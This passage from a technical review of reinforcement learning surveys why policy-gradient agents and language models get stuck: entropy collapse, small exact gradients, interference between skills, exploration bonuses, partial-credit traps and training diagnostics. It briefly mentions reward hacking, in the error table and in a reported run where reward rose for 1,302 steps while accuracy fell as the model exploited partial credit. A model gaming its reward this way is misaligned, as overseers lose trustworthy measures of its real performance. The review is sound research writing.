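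The researchers drew 800 step sizes at random between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁴ and trained agents with REINFORCE, using 50 episodes per update and at most 2,000 updates. A run succeeded if its recent average return, minus three standard errors, passed a threshold close to the best possible return. They repeated the experiment with linear policies and small neural networks, and with plain gradient ascent and RMSprop, an optimiser that rescales each part of the gradient by its recent size.

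Agents with step sizes below the best value learned more slowly but were still likely to find a good policy. Training times rose steeply above that value, and many runs failed. The best step size was at the edge of the failing region or just inside it, so a value tuned on one task could easily fail on a slightly different one.

Jordan and colleagues suspected that large steps made the policy nearly deterministic before it had found the distant goal. They tested three predictions of this hypothesis:

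- Larger steps should make entropy fall faster. They did, and the fall also became more erratic.
- Failed runs should have lower entropy than successful ones. The runs that went on for a long time all had low entropy. Entropy also fell quickly in some successful runs, which can happen when the agent favours the distant goal early on.
- Failure should not simply be a matter of updates overshooting and making the policy worse. Returns dropped sharply at times in both successful and failed runs, but the failed runs then stayed on a plateau with low entropy.

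A few agents found the distant goal long after their entropy had collapsed, so the collapse did not always trap them. If a committed agent reached that goal once in 10,000 episodes, it would do so about ten times during training. But the extra nine points would add only about 0.0009 to its expected return, so its exact gradient would be small too.

The experiment is good evidence that early commitment causes the failures. But it does not fully separate the causes, because the researchers set the step size but only measured the entropy. A stricter test would keep the large step size and force the agent to explore, as Chung and colleagues did in their bandit experiments.

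Jordan and colleagues also argue that ensuring every update improves the policy would not solve the problem. If an agent wanders without reaching either goal, each update that makes it more likely to walk to the nearby one is an improvement, but the agent ends up stuck always going there.

### PPO, a walking robot and unexplained failures

Jordan and colleagues ran at least 500 PPO agents for each of three entropy-bonus weights (0, 0.001 and 0.01) and found that PPO's clipping did not remove the sharp drop in success. With neural networks, final entropy varied with step size in a more complicated way than with REINFORCE. As the step size grew, final entropy fell, then rose, and then dropped suddenly where the failures began.

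They also trained PPO on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, for 100 million time steps, with 20 runs per step size. Ant's actions are continuous, so they measured the spread of the bell curve from which the policy draws them. The spread shrank as the step size rose above its best value, as the hypothesis predicts. At very large step sizes, the spread grew again while returns fell, which probably means training diverged, a different failure from the one the hypothesis describes.

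In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) studied gradient steps that overshoot. They estimated the policy gradient from a million time steps to keep noise low, then measured the return at points along the gradient direction. In many environments, the return stayed level or rose for a short distance and then fell sharply. They then trained agents briefly from 12 policies next to such a drop and 12 that were not. Starting next to a drop, A2C, an actor-critic method without PPO's clipping, lost between 0.3% and 8.5% of its reward, depending on the settings. From the other 12 policies, it improved in seven of eight settings.

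PPO's reward changed by at most 0.2% next to a drop, which Sullivan and colleagues take as support for the common view that clipping protects PPO. However, it changed by at most 0.4% elsewhere, so PPO may simply have moved very little. The A2C result is more informative because it shows that a step in nearly the right direction can ruin a policy by being too long, even with no shortage of exploration or gradient. In that case return falls suddenly, whereas Jordan and colleagues' overcommitted agents stayed on a plateau.

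Some failures in the two-goal world fit neither pattern. Neural-network policies sometimes failed even with small step sizes, especially when they drew continuous actions from a squashed bell curve. Jordan and colleagues suggest that the network's internal features may have collapsed, making it hard to switch to another policy. They also suggest that a single-peaked distribution can't represent heading for both goals without also covering the directions in between, which lead to neither.

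Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, notes that a deep agent may find good behaviour and still fail to learn it, because it has to compress its experience into a network. Berseth proposes a practical estimate of how far the learned policy falls short, which would help to detect this failure.

### Exact gradients that do not help

Razin and colleagues found that agents stayed stuck even when given exact gradients. Their 2023 theorem shows that a prompt's gradient must be small when its rewards vary little, and their experiments tested whether this matters in practice.

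They began with seven text datasets and two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base. They sampled ten outputs for each of 5,000 training inputs per dataset. Three datasets had what they call a "considerable amount" of inputs with near-zero reward spread and low average reward. These were NarrativeQA (answering questions about stories), ToTTo (describing a table in one sentence) and CommonGen (writing a sentence from given words). The models often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so all their outputs scored about equally badly.

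The table compares PPO with supervised training on reference answers. It includes IMDB, a film review dataset where low spread was not a problem.

| Dataset | Training reward before | After PPO | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 |
| ToTTo | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 |
| CommonGen | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 |
| IMDB | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

PPO also changed the average reward less on low-spread inputs than on others. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between an input's initial spread and the change in its average reward was 0.48 for PPO and 0.05 for supervised training. As Razin and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that small gradients caused the pattern. The models may have failed to sample any good answers, a problem that supervised training avoids by supplying them.

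To rule this out, the researchers turned to classification tasks, where they could calculate the exact gradient by looking up the reward for every possible label. They used handwritten digits, small photographs and pairs of sentences. They first trained each network to treat five labels as correct for each image and three for each sentence pair. During reinforcement learning, the single correct label earned a reward of 1 and the others earned −1. For 10% of the examples, the correct label was one the network had not learned to give.

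The networks quickly learned 90% of the examples but failed to reach a high reward on the other 10% in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients. Supervised training solved both groups quickly. Changing the learning rate made no noticeable difference. Raising the reward for wrong labels from −1 to 0.5 made no noticeable difference either, which shows that a low average reward was not the obstacle.

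This is the clearest evidence that an agent can lack gradient without lacking exploration. Low entropy can't explain the result, because a network that spreads its probability evenly over five wrong digits is far from deterministic.

For a simplified linear model, Razin and colleagues prove that the time reinforcement learning takes to learn the correct label grows at least as fast as one over the squared reward spread. The time supervised training takes grows at most as fast as the logarithm of one over the spread. If the correct label's initial probability falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, the lower bound for reinforcement learning becomes about 100 times larger, while the logarithm less than doubles.

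### Higher learning rates, temperature and supervised examples

On the text datasets, Razin and colleagues tried three common remedies: a higher learning rate, a higher temperature (which flattens the token probabilities), and an entropy bonus. The table gives the training rewards on NarrativeQA.

| Change to PPO | Training reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.101 |
| Learning rate 10, 100 or 1,000 times higher | 0.012, 0.053, 0.039 |
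| Temperature of 1.5, 2 or 2.5 | 0.077, 0.060, 0.044 |
| Entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | 0.080, 0.024, 0.011 |
| Supervised training first | 0.537 |

None of the three remedies improved the training reward on ToTTo or CommonGen either. Like Adam's rescaling, a higher learning rate doesn't restore the share of low-spread inputs in the update. A higher temperature and an entropy bonus do make the outputs more varied, but if ten tokens were equally likely at each of 20 positions, the model would be choosing among 10²⁰ answers, nearly all of them useless. The more random text may therefore not have included any good answers, so we can't infer from the failure of these two remedies whether the model was short of exploration or short of gradient.

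A short supervised stage was far more effective. On some datasets, 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual supervised steps were enough for later reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after the full supervised stage, even though the briefly trained model started out noticeably worse. The short stage also greatly reduced the number of low-spread inputs. However, we can't tell from this result whether the agent was short of exploration or short of gradient, because making good answers more likely increases both the number of successes it samples and its exact gradient.

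### When several skills share a network

Exact gradients can also be small because learning one skill holds back another. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa et al., 2019) describes this as a combination of two conditions. The skills compete for shared parameters, so improving one makes another worse, and the agent learns little about a skill it performs badly. On-policy sampling produces the second condition.

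Their smallest example is a bandit with two situations, each with a different correct arm. Each situation has its own parameter, and a third, shared parameter favours the same arm in both. Let J₁ and J₂ be the chances of choosing correctly in the two situations. Under the exact gradient, with very small steps, J₁ changes at the rate

2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂),

and J₂ follows the same formula with the indices swapped. The subtracted term is the interference. With J₁ = 0.1 and J₂ = 0.3, J₂ rises at a rate of 0.069 while J₁ falls at a rate of 0.003. The agent gets worse at the skill it most needs to learn.

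Once an agent has mastered one of two skills, the interference between them disappears, but J₁, the expected reward from the unlearned skill, may be tiny. At J₁ = 0.01 and J₂ = 0.99, total reward rises about 640 times more slowly than at J₁ = J₂ = 0.5, although the total is 1 in both cases. Schaul and colleagues calculate that about 59% of agents that start with both skills close to zero begin in a region where one skill improves at the other's expense. With eight skills, agents typically learned the later ones one at a time, and each plateau lasted much longer than the one before.

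The researchers then removed each condition separately. Giving each situation its own parameters stopped the competition and made plateaus much rarer. Plateaus also became rarer when the agent sampled actions uniformly at random or trained on the correct answers, because it could then learn a skill even while performing it badly. Random sampling helps here only because the updates have no importance weights. With weights, the expected update would again be the on-policy gradient, and the plateau would return.

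The calculation involves no sampling noise and no untried actions, so it supports the view that agents can be short of gradient. However, the evidence comes from small bandits. Schaul and colleagues suspect the same process causes plateaus in Atari games, but note that many deep agents show no plateaus. They suggest checking a particular agent by holding its training data fixed or changing its network, and seeing whether the plateau shrinks.

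Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, blame ray interference for a similar failure in a language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They trained it on 256 mathematics problems that it almost never solved and 256 that it solved about 30% of the time, hoping that skills from the easier problems would transfer. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first than when it trained on them alone, but its progress levelled off lower. Mixing in problems with a 60% success rate was worse still.

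In a test with just two problems, the model improved quickly on an unrelated easy problem but stagnated on the hard one. A closely related easy problem did less harm, but the model still learned the hard one more slowly than it did without any easy problem. These results are consistent with interference, but easier problems can also dominate a batch because their gradients are larger. Comparing the directions of the two problems' gradients would help distinguish these explanations, since interference requires the gradients to conflict.

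### What an exploration bonus changes

Exploration bonuses are the usual remedy for a stuck agent. Bolland and colleagues show that these bonuses can help by changing the objective the agent optimizes or by making its gradient estimates more useful.

Bolland and colleagues illustrate the change in objective with the car that rests on the higher of two valley floors. A bonus for visiting a wide range of positions can remove the local maximum that keeps the car there. If the bonus has too little weight, the local maximum remains, and if it has too much, the single maximum left may correspond to a policy that drives the car poorly. With a weight of 0.1, the objective had a single maximum, and the policy there was close to the best one. A designer can't count on finding such a weight in every task. Potential-based bonuses preserve the best policy, but Bolland and colleagues point out that these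 bonuses don't remove local maxima.

Their second example is a corridor of 15 tiles with a reward of 100 at the far end. The agent moves right with a fixed probability θ, and each attempted move succeeds only 30% of the time. The return has no local maximum below θ = 1 and rises from about 5 at θ = 0.5 to more than 60 at θ = 1, so the exact gradient is large. But each update uses a batch of only eight runs of 100 steps. At θ = 0.5, a run reaches the end about 2% of the time, so roughly seven batches in eight contain no reward and give a gradient of zero. This agent is short of exploration, and a bonus makes each update more likely to point in the right direction, even though the original objective did not need fixing.

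Bolland and colleagues also tested neural-network policies in small mazes. In one version, every move carried a 1-point penalty and reaching the target earned 1,000 points. Agents without an exploration bonus often learned to stand still. This was a failure to learn, because with the discount factor of 0.98, even a target 30 moves away is worth more than 500 points after the penalties. Bonuses for varied actions or positions got agents moving, but the action bonus tended to leave them acting at random. In the two mazes where agents learned well without a bonus, adding one made the final policy worse.

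Most agents no longer needed a bonus once the cost of moving was removed. But in two mazes, only the bonus for visiting varied positions led to a good policy. Random actions often cancel out, so an agent can have high policy entropy and still stay close to where it started.

The size of the reward determines how much an entropy bonus matters. In Jordan and colleagues' world, a weight of 0.01 gives a bonus of at most 0.022 per step on average, which is twice the cost of a step but tiny compared with the nine-point gap between the goals. An entropy bonus also weakens once a softmax policy has committed. In the two-armed bandit, a bonus with weight β pushes θ towards an even split by

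β p(1 − p) log((1 − p)/p).

At p = 0.01 and β = 0.01, the bonus adds 0.00045 to the reward's push of 0.0099, an increase of less than 5%. A small bonus is therefore better at preventing early commitment than at reversing it.

A large bonus can cause the opposite problem. When Qu and colleagues added one while training on hard problems, the model's entropy grew out of control early and never recovered, and the share of problems it could solve stayed close to what ordinary training achieved. Loosening PPO-style clipping, so that rare correct answers could have more influence, also raised entropy without helping. Rewarding the model when at least one of several attempts succeeded didn't help either, because that still requires a success.

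### Help that relieves both shortages

Qu and colleagues had more success when they put the beginning of a human-written solution in the prompt. The model wrote the rest and learned only from its own attempts, both with and without the hint. Trained this way, it solved about 10% more of the hard training problems within 16 attempts. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it scored up to 58% on the first attempt, compared with 48% for the original model.

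A hint eases both the shortage of exploration and the shortage of gradient. Suppose it raises the success rate p on a problem from 0.1% to 25%. The chance that a group of eight attempts gives no learning signal falls from 99% to 10%, and p(1 − p) rises from 0.001 to 0.19. An improvement after adding the hint therefore doesn't show which shortage mattered more, although a designer who only wants the agent to learn may not need to know.

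In the two-problem test, the model trained on the hard problem alone often earned nothing until one attempt happened to succeed, and then it learned quickly. This suggests that it had mainly lacked successful examples. By contrast, Razin and colleagues' classifiers had the reward for every label from the start and still barely changed.

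## Do richer rewards free an agent or trap it?

A hint makes success more common without changing what earns reward. Designers can also change the reward itself by giving partial credit, so that attempts that would all score zero under a pass-or-fail reward can earn different rewards. But partial credit also rewards the agent for repeating a mediocre answer.

### A partial answer that outgrows the correct one

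Suppose a language model gives a correct answer with probability 0.01, a partly correct one with probability 0.30 and a wrong one with probability 0.69. If each answer has its own preference, the exact gradient for that preference is the answer's probability times its advantage. The average reward is 0.16 with partial credit and 0.01 without it.

| Answer | Probability | Reward with partial credit | Growth of preference | Reward without it | Growth of preference |
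|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.01 | 1 | +0.0084 | 1 | +0.0099 |
| Partial | 0.30 | 0.5 | +0.102 | 0 | −0.0030 |
| Wrong | 0.69 | 0 | −0.110 | 0 | −0.0069 |

With partial credit, the preference for the partially correct answer grows about 12 times as fast as the preference for the correct one. This is because the model produces the partially correct answer 30 times as often, which outweighs its smaller advantage. Without partial credit, only the preference for the correct answer grows.

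With a step size of 0.1, the correct answer takes about 700 updates to reach a probability of 50% without partial credit, and more than 6,000 with it. Partial credit helps at first, because the wrong answer loses probability quickly and the correct one picks up some of it, rising to 1.1% by about update 40. The partial answer then climbs to 99%, and the correct one drops to just under 0.4% before slowly recovering.

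This calculation uses exact gradients, so it leaves out the main attraction of partial credit, which is that more of the sampled groups give a learning signal. In GRPO with groups of eight, 92% of groups would give no learning signal without partial credit, and only 5% would give none with it. However, 87% of all groups would contain partial and wrong answers but no correct one, and those groups can only make the partial answer more likely.

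In this example, a partial reward below about 0.06 lets the correct answer's preference grow faster than the others'. But GRPO undoes this benefit by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with two partial answers and six wrong ones, the partial answers get an advantage of 1.73 whether they earn 0.5 or 0.06.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete analysis of this trap. It compares the reward used in training with a "ground truth" reward that captures what the designer wants, and sorts the differences between the two by their effect on learning.

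| Error in the training reward | Effect on the true reward |
|---|---|
| A bad answer earns more than the best one | Harmful: can lead to reward hacking |
| A common bad answer earns a middling reward | Harmful: can stall learning |
| An answer has the wrong reward, but one below the policy's starting average | Usually benign |
| An answer the policy almost never gives has the wrong reward | Usually benign |
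| A mediocre answer, more common than the best one, earns a low reward | Can be beneficial |

If the designer wants only fully correct answers, partial credit is an error of the second kind. If partial answers have some real value, withholding credit for them is an error of the last kind, and that error can speed up learning.

Policies trained on two different rewards provably stay close if the rewards differ only on sufficiently rare answers, but how rare those answers must be depends exponentially on the length of training. A rare exploit with a high reward can therefore still come to dominate the policy over a long training run.

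### The theorem on mediocre answers

The main theorem compares two agents that start from the same policy. One trains on the true reward, in which a mediocre answer earns more than the policy's average but less than the best answer. The other trains on a reward in which the mediocre answer earns as little as a bad one. If the best answer is rare enough at the start, the agent trained on the true reward takes longer to approach the best reward, and the difference in time can be arbitrarily large.

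In the proof, the mediocre answer's preference grows so much faster than the best answer's that the best answer loses probability until the policy is almost certain to give the mediocre one, and the gradient is then tiny. If the best answer starts with probability p, the first agent needs time at least on the order of p^(−14/13), while the second needs at most on the order of 1/p.

The guaranteed ratio between these rates can be arbitrarily large, but it grows only as p^(−1/13), so making the best answer a million times rarer multiplies it by about 2.9. The guarantee also holds only for a narrow range of starting conditions. For rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the wrong answers must start with between 2.5% and 5% of the probability and the correct answer with less than about eight in a million. The agent therefore starts by giving the partial answer about 95% of the time or more. The three-answer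 example above shows the same behaviour, although it falls well outside these conditions.

In controlled experiments, Shang and colleagues gave a policy five possible answers. The best answer earned a reward of 1, a mediocre one earned 0.8, and the other three earned −1. The mediocre answer started with a probability of 0.5 and the best one with 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. With these rewards, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre answer and stagnated. When the mediocre answer also earned −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. The delay was longest when the best answer started at 0.05, and the pattern was the same with exact gradients and with REINFORCE.

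A large spread in rewards at the start of training does not guarantee fast learning later, which complicates the view that agents get stuck because their rewards differ too little. In the three-answer example, partial credit raises the initial variance of reward from about 0.010 to 0.059, yet learning takes much longer. Shang and colleagues point out that the variance collapses during training. In the example, it falls to about 0.002 when nearly every answer is the one that earns partial credit.

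The theorem also assumes that learning one answer has no direct effect on the preference for another, but answers in a real network share parameters. If the features of the partial and correct answers overlap, with an inner product of 0.1, the growth of the partial answer adds 0.0102 to the correct answer's growth of 0.0084, more than doubling it. Shang and colleagues prove that a positive overlap can remove the trap, and that with a very strong overlap the agent may need the partial credit to reach the best answer. A negative overlap makes the trap worse and can keep the agent from ever escaping.

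They also used the categories to evaluate reward models. Their "harm-aware" accuracy does not count a ranking mistake if every worse answer scores below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models and four language models, this measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The same reward errors can evidently harm one policy but not another. One reward model, with an ordinary accuracy of 83%, produced the largest gain of the 13 for OLMo-2-1B but sharply lowered true reward for Llama-3.2-1B.

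### Half marks for half the instructions

Shang and colleagues tested partial credit directly by comparing two rewards. They added two constraints to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb, and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,000 steps. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the response met, and the other gave 1 only if it met both.

When the model started out noticeably better at one of the two constraints, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. Both rewards tended to work when the constraints were about equally hard. Experiments with Llama-3.2-3B and OLMo-2-1B gave similar results.

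A simple calculation helps to explain the pattern. Suppose the model meets the two constraints independently, the easy one with probability e and the hard one with probability q. With partial credit, the gradient for the hard constraint is 0.5 q(1 − q). With the all-or-nothing reward, it is e q(1 − q), because meeting the hard constraint is rewarded only if the answer also meets the easy one. The all-or-nothing reward therefore gives the larger gradient when e exceeds one half. With e = 0.9 and q = 0.01, its gradient is 1.8 times as large, or about three times as large after GRPO divides by the standard deviation in a large group.

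But in the setting where the all-or-nothing reward did better, the model learned both constraints in only about half the runs and neither in the others. A designer who can do several runs and needs fully correct answers may still prefer this reward. For a designer who can do only a single run, reliably meeting one constraint could be better.

The researchers chose constraint pairs that showed representative behaviour, so the results don't measure how common the trap is. They also found exceptions, in which the model learned both constraints quickly from partial credit even though one had started out much easier. In some of these cases the all-or-nothing reward failed, often because the model almost never met both constraints at the start.

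### Credit for an unbroken chain

The strongest evidence for partial credit on hard problems comes from *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which splits mathematics problems into sub-questions with answers that software can check. The model sees the sub-questions but not their answers. It earns credit for a sub-answer only if that answer and all the earlier ones are correct.

A model earns 0.25 for getting the first two of four sub-questions right, 0.5 for getting all four right, and 1 for also solving the main problem. If it gets the first sub-question wrong, it earns nothing, even if it guesses the rest correctly. Sub-questions are used only when fewer than half of eight ordinary attempts succeed, so the partial credit disappears once the model can solve the problem.

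Qwen3-8B trained this way on 2,400 problems reached an average accuracy of 65.86% on four tests, compared with 55.80% for ordinary GRPO. With training problems from another collection, the averages were 62.36% and 53.58%. But the sub-questions also act as hints, and the model solved problems more often when they were in the prompt, so part of the gain may come from easier problems rather than partial credit. A comparison that kept the sub-questions but rewarded only the final answer would separate the effect of the hints from that of partial credit. Hard problems also got a second set of attempts, which required extra computation.

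In a second stage, Liu and colleagues removed the sub-questions and gave no reward for a wrong final answer, while a language model judged the quality of the steps in correct solutions. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends a similar order, with partial credit while the reward is stuck at zero, then rewards that depend on correctness once the model starts to exploit the partial credit. The handbook describes a run in which reward climbed for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell.

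### Goal rewards and action penalties

A reward can also help an agent explore even if it doesn't distinguish better states from worse ones. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) compared a reward for reaching the goal with a penalty for every action, using Q-learning agents.

Suppose the agent has to make 20 correct binary choices in a row, and any mistake sends it back to the start. If all values start at zero and only the goal earns reward, every value stays at zero until the agent reaches the goal, which takes about 2.1 million actions on average if it breaks ties at random. If each action earns a reward of −1 instead, the value of a choice falls below zero once the agent has tried it. The untried alternative then has the higher value, so the agent explores systematically.

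Koenig and Simmons prove that this change makes the problem tractable, meaning that the number of actions an agent needs to reach the goal in the worst case grows only polynomially with the size of the task. Starting with suitably high values has the same effect. Their earlier *Exploration with and without a Map* uses the same worst-case measure.

The result doesn't carry over directly to policy gradients. If every action carries the same penalty and all failed episodes last equally long, those episodes all have the same return. The penalty is then only a negative offset, which a baseline removes, leaving no gradient.

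### Hints that rule out part of the search

Shaping can help most when it steers an agent away from areas not worth exploring. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) give an agent a rough estimate of each state's value and assume that the true value is never more than β times the estimate. Their algorithm uses this upper limit to discard unpromising actions and scales a bonus for rarely tried actions by the estimate.

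For example, suppose the best route from a junction is worth 0.8 and the hint gives a side corridor an estimated value of 0.4. With β = 1.5, the corridor can be worth at most 0.6, so the agent soon stops exploring it and everything beyond it. With β = 2.5, the limit is 1.0, so the agent can't rule the corridor out.

Gupta and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret, the total reward an agent loses by not acting optimally from the start. The limit's main term grows with the square root of the number of states that the hint can't rule out, so halving that number cuts the term by about 29%.

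The algorithm was tested in an open grid and two mazes. The gain was large in a double corridor, where the agent started in the middle and the goal lay on one side, because the hint let the agent ignore the other side. The gain was much smaller in a single corridor, which leaves little to rule out. Very inaccurate estimates slowed learning, especially where only a few paths led to the goal.

These hints are less likely to trap the agent than ordinary partial credit. They guide exploration, and the exploration bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience, so no mediocre state keeps giving extra reward. The guarantee fails if an estimate is so low that the upper limit excludes the best route. The algorithm also plans with a learned model of the environment, so the proof doesn't show that adding the same hints to a policy-gradient reward would be equally safe.

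### Reward functions fitted to one algorithm

Designers usually find a richer reward by trial and error, so it can suit one learning algorithm and fail with another. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a small grid where an agent has to eat as often as possible but can only eat when it isn't thirsty. Food and water are in different corners. The reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

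The researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions, ranked the functions by how much time the agents spent without hunger, and repeated this with other settings. They also compared 107 reward functions across algorithms. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
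| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| PPO and DDQN, a deep version of Q-learning | −0.04 |

Each score is an average of only ten runs, and noise in the scores lowers such correlations. But some differences were too large to be noise. One reward function gave total scores of about 94,000 with a discount factor of 0.8 and 13,000 with 0.99, over 1,000 runs each. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 reward functions was the plain measure of success, which gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise.

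Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly graduate students, to train the best agent they could. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain measure, yet 97% of participants added other rewards. In 53% of cases, the final reward function favoured the wrong behaviour in at least one layout of the grid.

A common cause was ranking the four states by how good they seemed. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which made staying at the water and drinking forever the best policy. This trap differs from the one in Shang and colleagues' theorem because better learning would only lead the agent to it sooner.

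Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted it. The criterion for overfitting was loose. A participant counted if any of their earlier reward functions did much better than the final one with any of three standard algorithms, regardless of which algorithm the participant had used. One person's earlier function scored 138,092 with DDQN, while the final one, with rewards up to 150 times as large, scored 1,031. The larger reward scale alone might explain much of that failure.

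### Curiosity and the noisy television

Curiosity bonuses reward the agent for reaching new states, whether or not those states are good. The bonus is often based on how badly the agent predicts what it will see next. As the agent learns to predict what it sees in one place, the bonus there fades and the agent moves on.

A bonus for outcomes the agent can't predict fails when something stays unpredictable. Burda and colleagues (2018) put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel. The next picture was random, so the agent could keep earning the bonus by watching, and it became much slower to find the goal.

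Suppose the random pictures leave an average squared prediction error of 0.04 per step, and the bonus equals that error. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching forever earns a discounted return of 4. If the goal is worth 1, watching the television is the better choice under the combined reward, so an agent that keeps watching has learned correctly. A bonus for rarely seen states can fail in the same way if every random picture counts as a new state.

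One remedy, random network distillation, rewards the agent for errors in predicting a fixed random network's output from the same image the network receives. That output depends only on the current image, so the agent no longer gets a bonus for being unable to predict the next one. A designer can also phase out the bonus, but the agent may already have formed a habit by then.

### Rewards for each turn

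The same dispute now arises with language-model agents that search the web or talk to users over many turns. If only the final result earns reward, every turn in a successful run gets the same credit, including mistakes that the agent later repaired. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) keeps this final reward but adds credit based on how the user reacts to each turn.

The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes several other sources of turn-by-turn credit. Some methods ask another language model to judge each turn. Another method, ITPO, derives a reward from changes in the agent's probabilities. In tutoring and recommendation tasks, it performed about as well as separately trained critics with a fraction of the compute.

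Whether richer rewards help a stuck agent depends on whether its failed runs can still earn credit. *TAMTRL* (2026) uses a teacher model to score each turn, but keeps those scores only if the final answer is correct. Otherwise, every turn gets zero. This prevents a model from earning reward for good-looking turns that lead to wrong answers, but it gives no help to a model that always fails.

*TRACE* (2026) takes the other approach and rewards the change in the estimated value of the agent's position. If the estimate goes from 0.2 to 0.5, then 0.4, then 0.9, the three turns get +0.3, −0.1 and +0.5. Even a failed run can therefore provide a signal. Moving back and forth earns nothing overall, as with potential-based shaping, although the cancellation is less exact in *TRACE* because it passes credit back over several turns. However, a wrong value estimate can reward a bad turn every time, like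 the inaccurate critic at λ = 0.

*VETTA* (2026) leaves the reward unchanged and trains a critic to estimate separate advantages for whole turns and for the tokens within them. It reports strong results on four agent benchmarks with different kinds of reward. Such a critic can assign credit more precisely, but it still has to learn from rewards the agent has received.

### When each side is right

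Partial credit is most useful when correct answers are too rare to sample. In Shang and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, each training step used 1,536 answers. A success rate of one in a thousand would give one or two correct answers per step, enough to learn from without partial credit. At one in a million, the first success would take about 650 steps on average, most of a 1,000-step run.

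The effect of rewarding a partial answer also depends on what the agent learns from it. Correct early steps in a proof are usually part of the full solution, so rewarding them should make the solution more likely. But learning to meet an easy formatting rule may not help the agent meet a hard one at all. The agent is most likely to get trapped when the partial answer is much more common than the correct one and the two share little.

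A designer can often use partial credit first and remove it later. Shang and colleagues cite a study of models that almost never gave fully correct answers, in which this worked better than an all-or-nothing reward from the start. But a late switch slows learning. In the three-answer example, if the designer removes partial credit at update 40, the correct answer reaches a probability of one half after about 680 total updates. If the designer waits until update 400, when the partial answer already has 96% of the probability, it takes about 1,500 total updates.

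## Which training measurements reveal the cause?

A single training run for a large language model may take weeks, so most teams can't repeat it with one part changed. They have to rely on what the software logs during the run.

### What each measurement misses

Mean reward, the average return over a batch, doesn't show how successes are distributed across prompts. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. If the model solves every prompt half the time, under 1% of groups of eight answers have identical rewards and so give GRPO no learning signal. If it always solves half the prompts and never solves the others, every group has identical rewards. Mean reward is 0.5 in both cases, but GRPO can improve only the first model.

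Reward spread is the standard deviation of reward across answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The standard deviation over the whole batch is the wrong measure because it also includes differences between prompts. In the example above, it is 0.5 for both models.

The share of silent groups, those with no variation in reward, is easy to compute. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu and colleagues) uses its complement, the share of prompts with some variation in reward. The count should separate groups in which every attempt fails from groups in which every attempt passes, since only the first kind is a problem.

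Policy entropy, usually averaged over the generated tokens, doesn't show which actions the policy favours. In the two-armed bandit, entropy is 0.06 whether the agent picks the better arm 99% of the time or 1% of the time.

The gradient norm is the length of the estimated gradient vector. Its expected square is the squared length of the true gradient plus the variance of the estimate, so a large norm can be mostly noise. In the bandit with rewards of 101 and 100 and no baseline, nearly all of it is noise. The dot product of gradient estimates from two independent halves of a batch averages to the squared length of the true gradient, which helps separate the true gradient from the noise. Penalties and bonuses also contribute to the norm, so the software should log their gradients separately.

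Episode length is the number of tokens or turns, and repetition is the share of phrases or actions that recur. Both need to be compared across prompts, because an agent can vary its wording on each prompt and still treat every prompt the same way.

### Why a loss near zero proves little

In GRPO, the training loss on freshly sampled answers is zero however good or bad the policy is. The ratio of new to old probability is exactly 1 on these answers, so the loss is minus the average advantage, and the advantages in each group add up to zero by construction. A loss near zero is therefore much less informative than in supervised learning, where it means that the model fits its training data.

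The gradient can still be large when the loss is 0, because it averages the product of each advantage and ∇ log π for that answer. Take two pulls in the bandit at p = 0.5, one of each arm, with rewards of 1 and 0. The advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, and so are the values of ∇ log π. The average advantage and the loss are both 0, but the average product is 0.25. A silent group also has a loss of 0, but its gradient is 0 too, so the loss doesn't distinguish the two cases.

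The loss moves away from zero when the software makes several updates on the same answers or adds a KL penalty, but this movement doesn't measure progress in either case. A critic's loss is just as ambiguous, because if an agent stands still in every episode, its critic soon predicts the return almost perfectly.

### RAGEN and the echo trap

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, looked for early signs of collapse in language-model agents. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on three small tasks, and one with three billion on a fourth:

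- **Bandit:** The model chooses between two named arms. Phoenix always pays 0.15. Dragon pays 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average but usually pays less.
- **Sokoban:** The model pushes a box onto a target and can't pull it back. Solving the puzzle earns 10, a box on its target earns 1, a box off its target costs 1, and each action costs 0.1.
- **Frozen Lake:** The model crosses slippery ice to a goal worth 1. A move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time.
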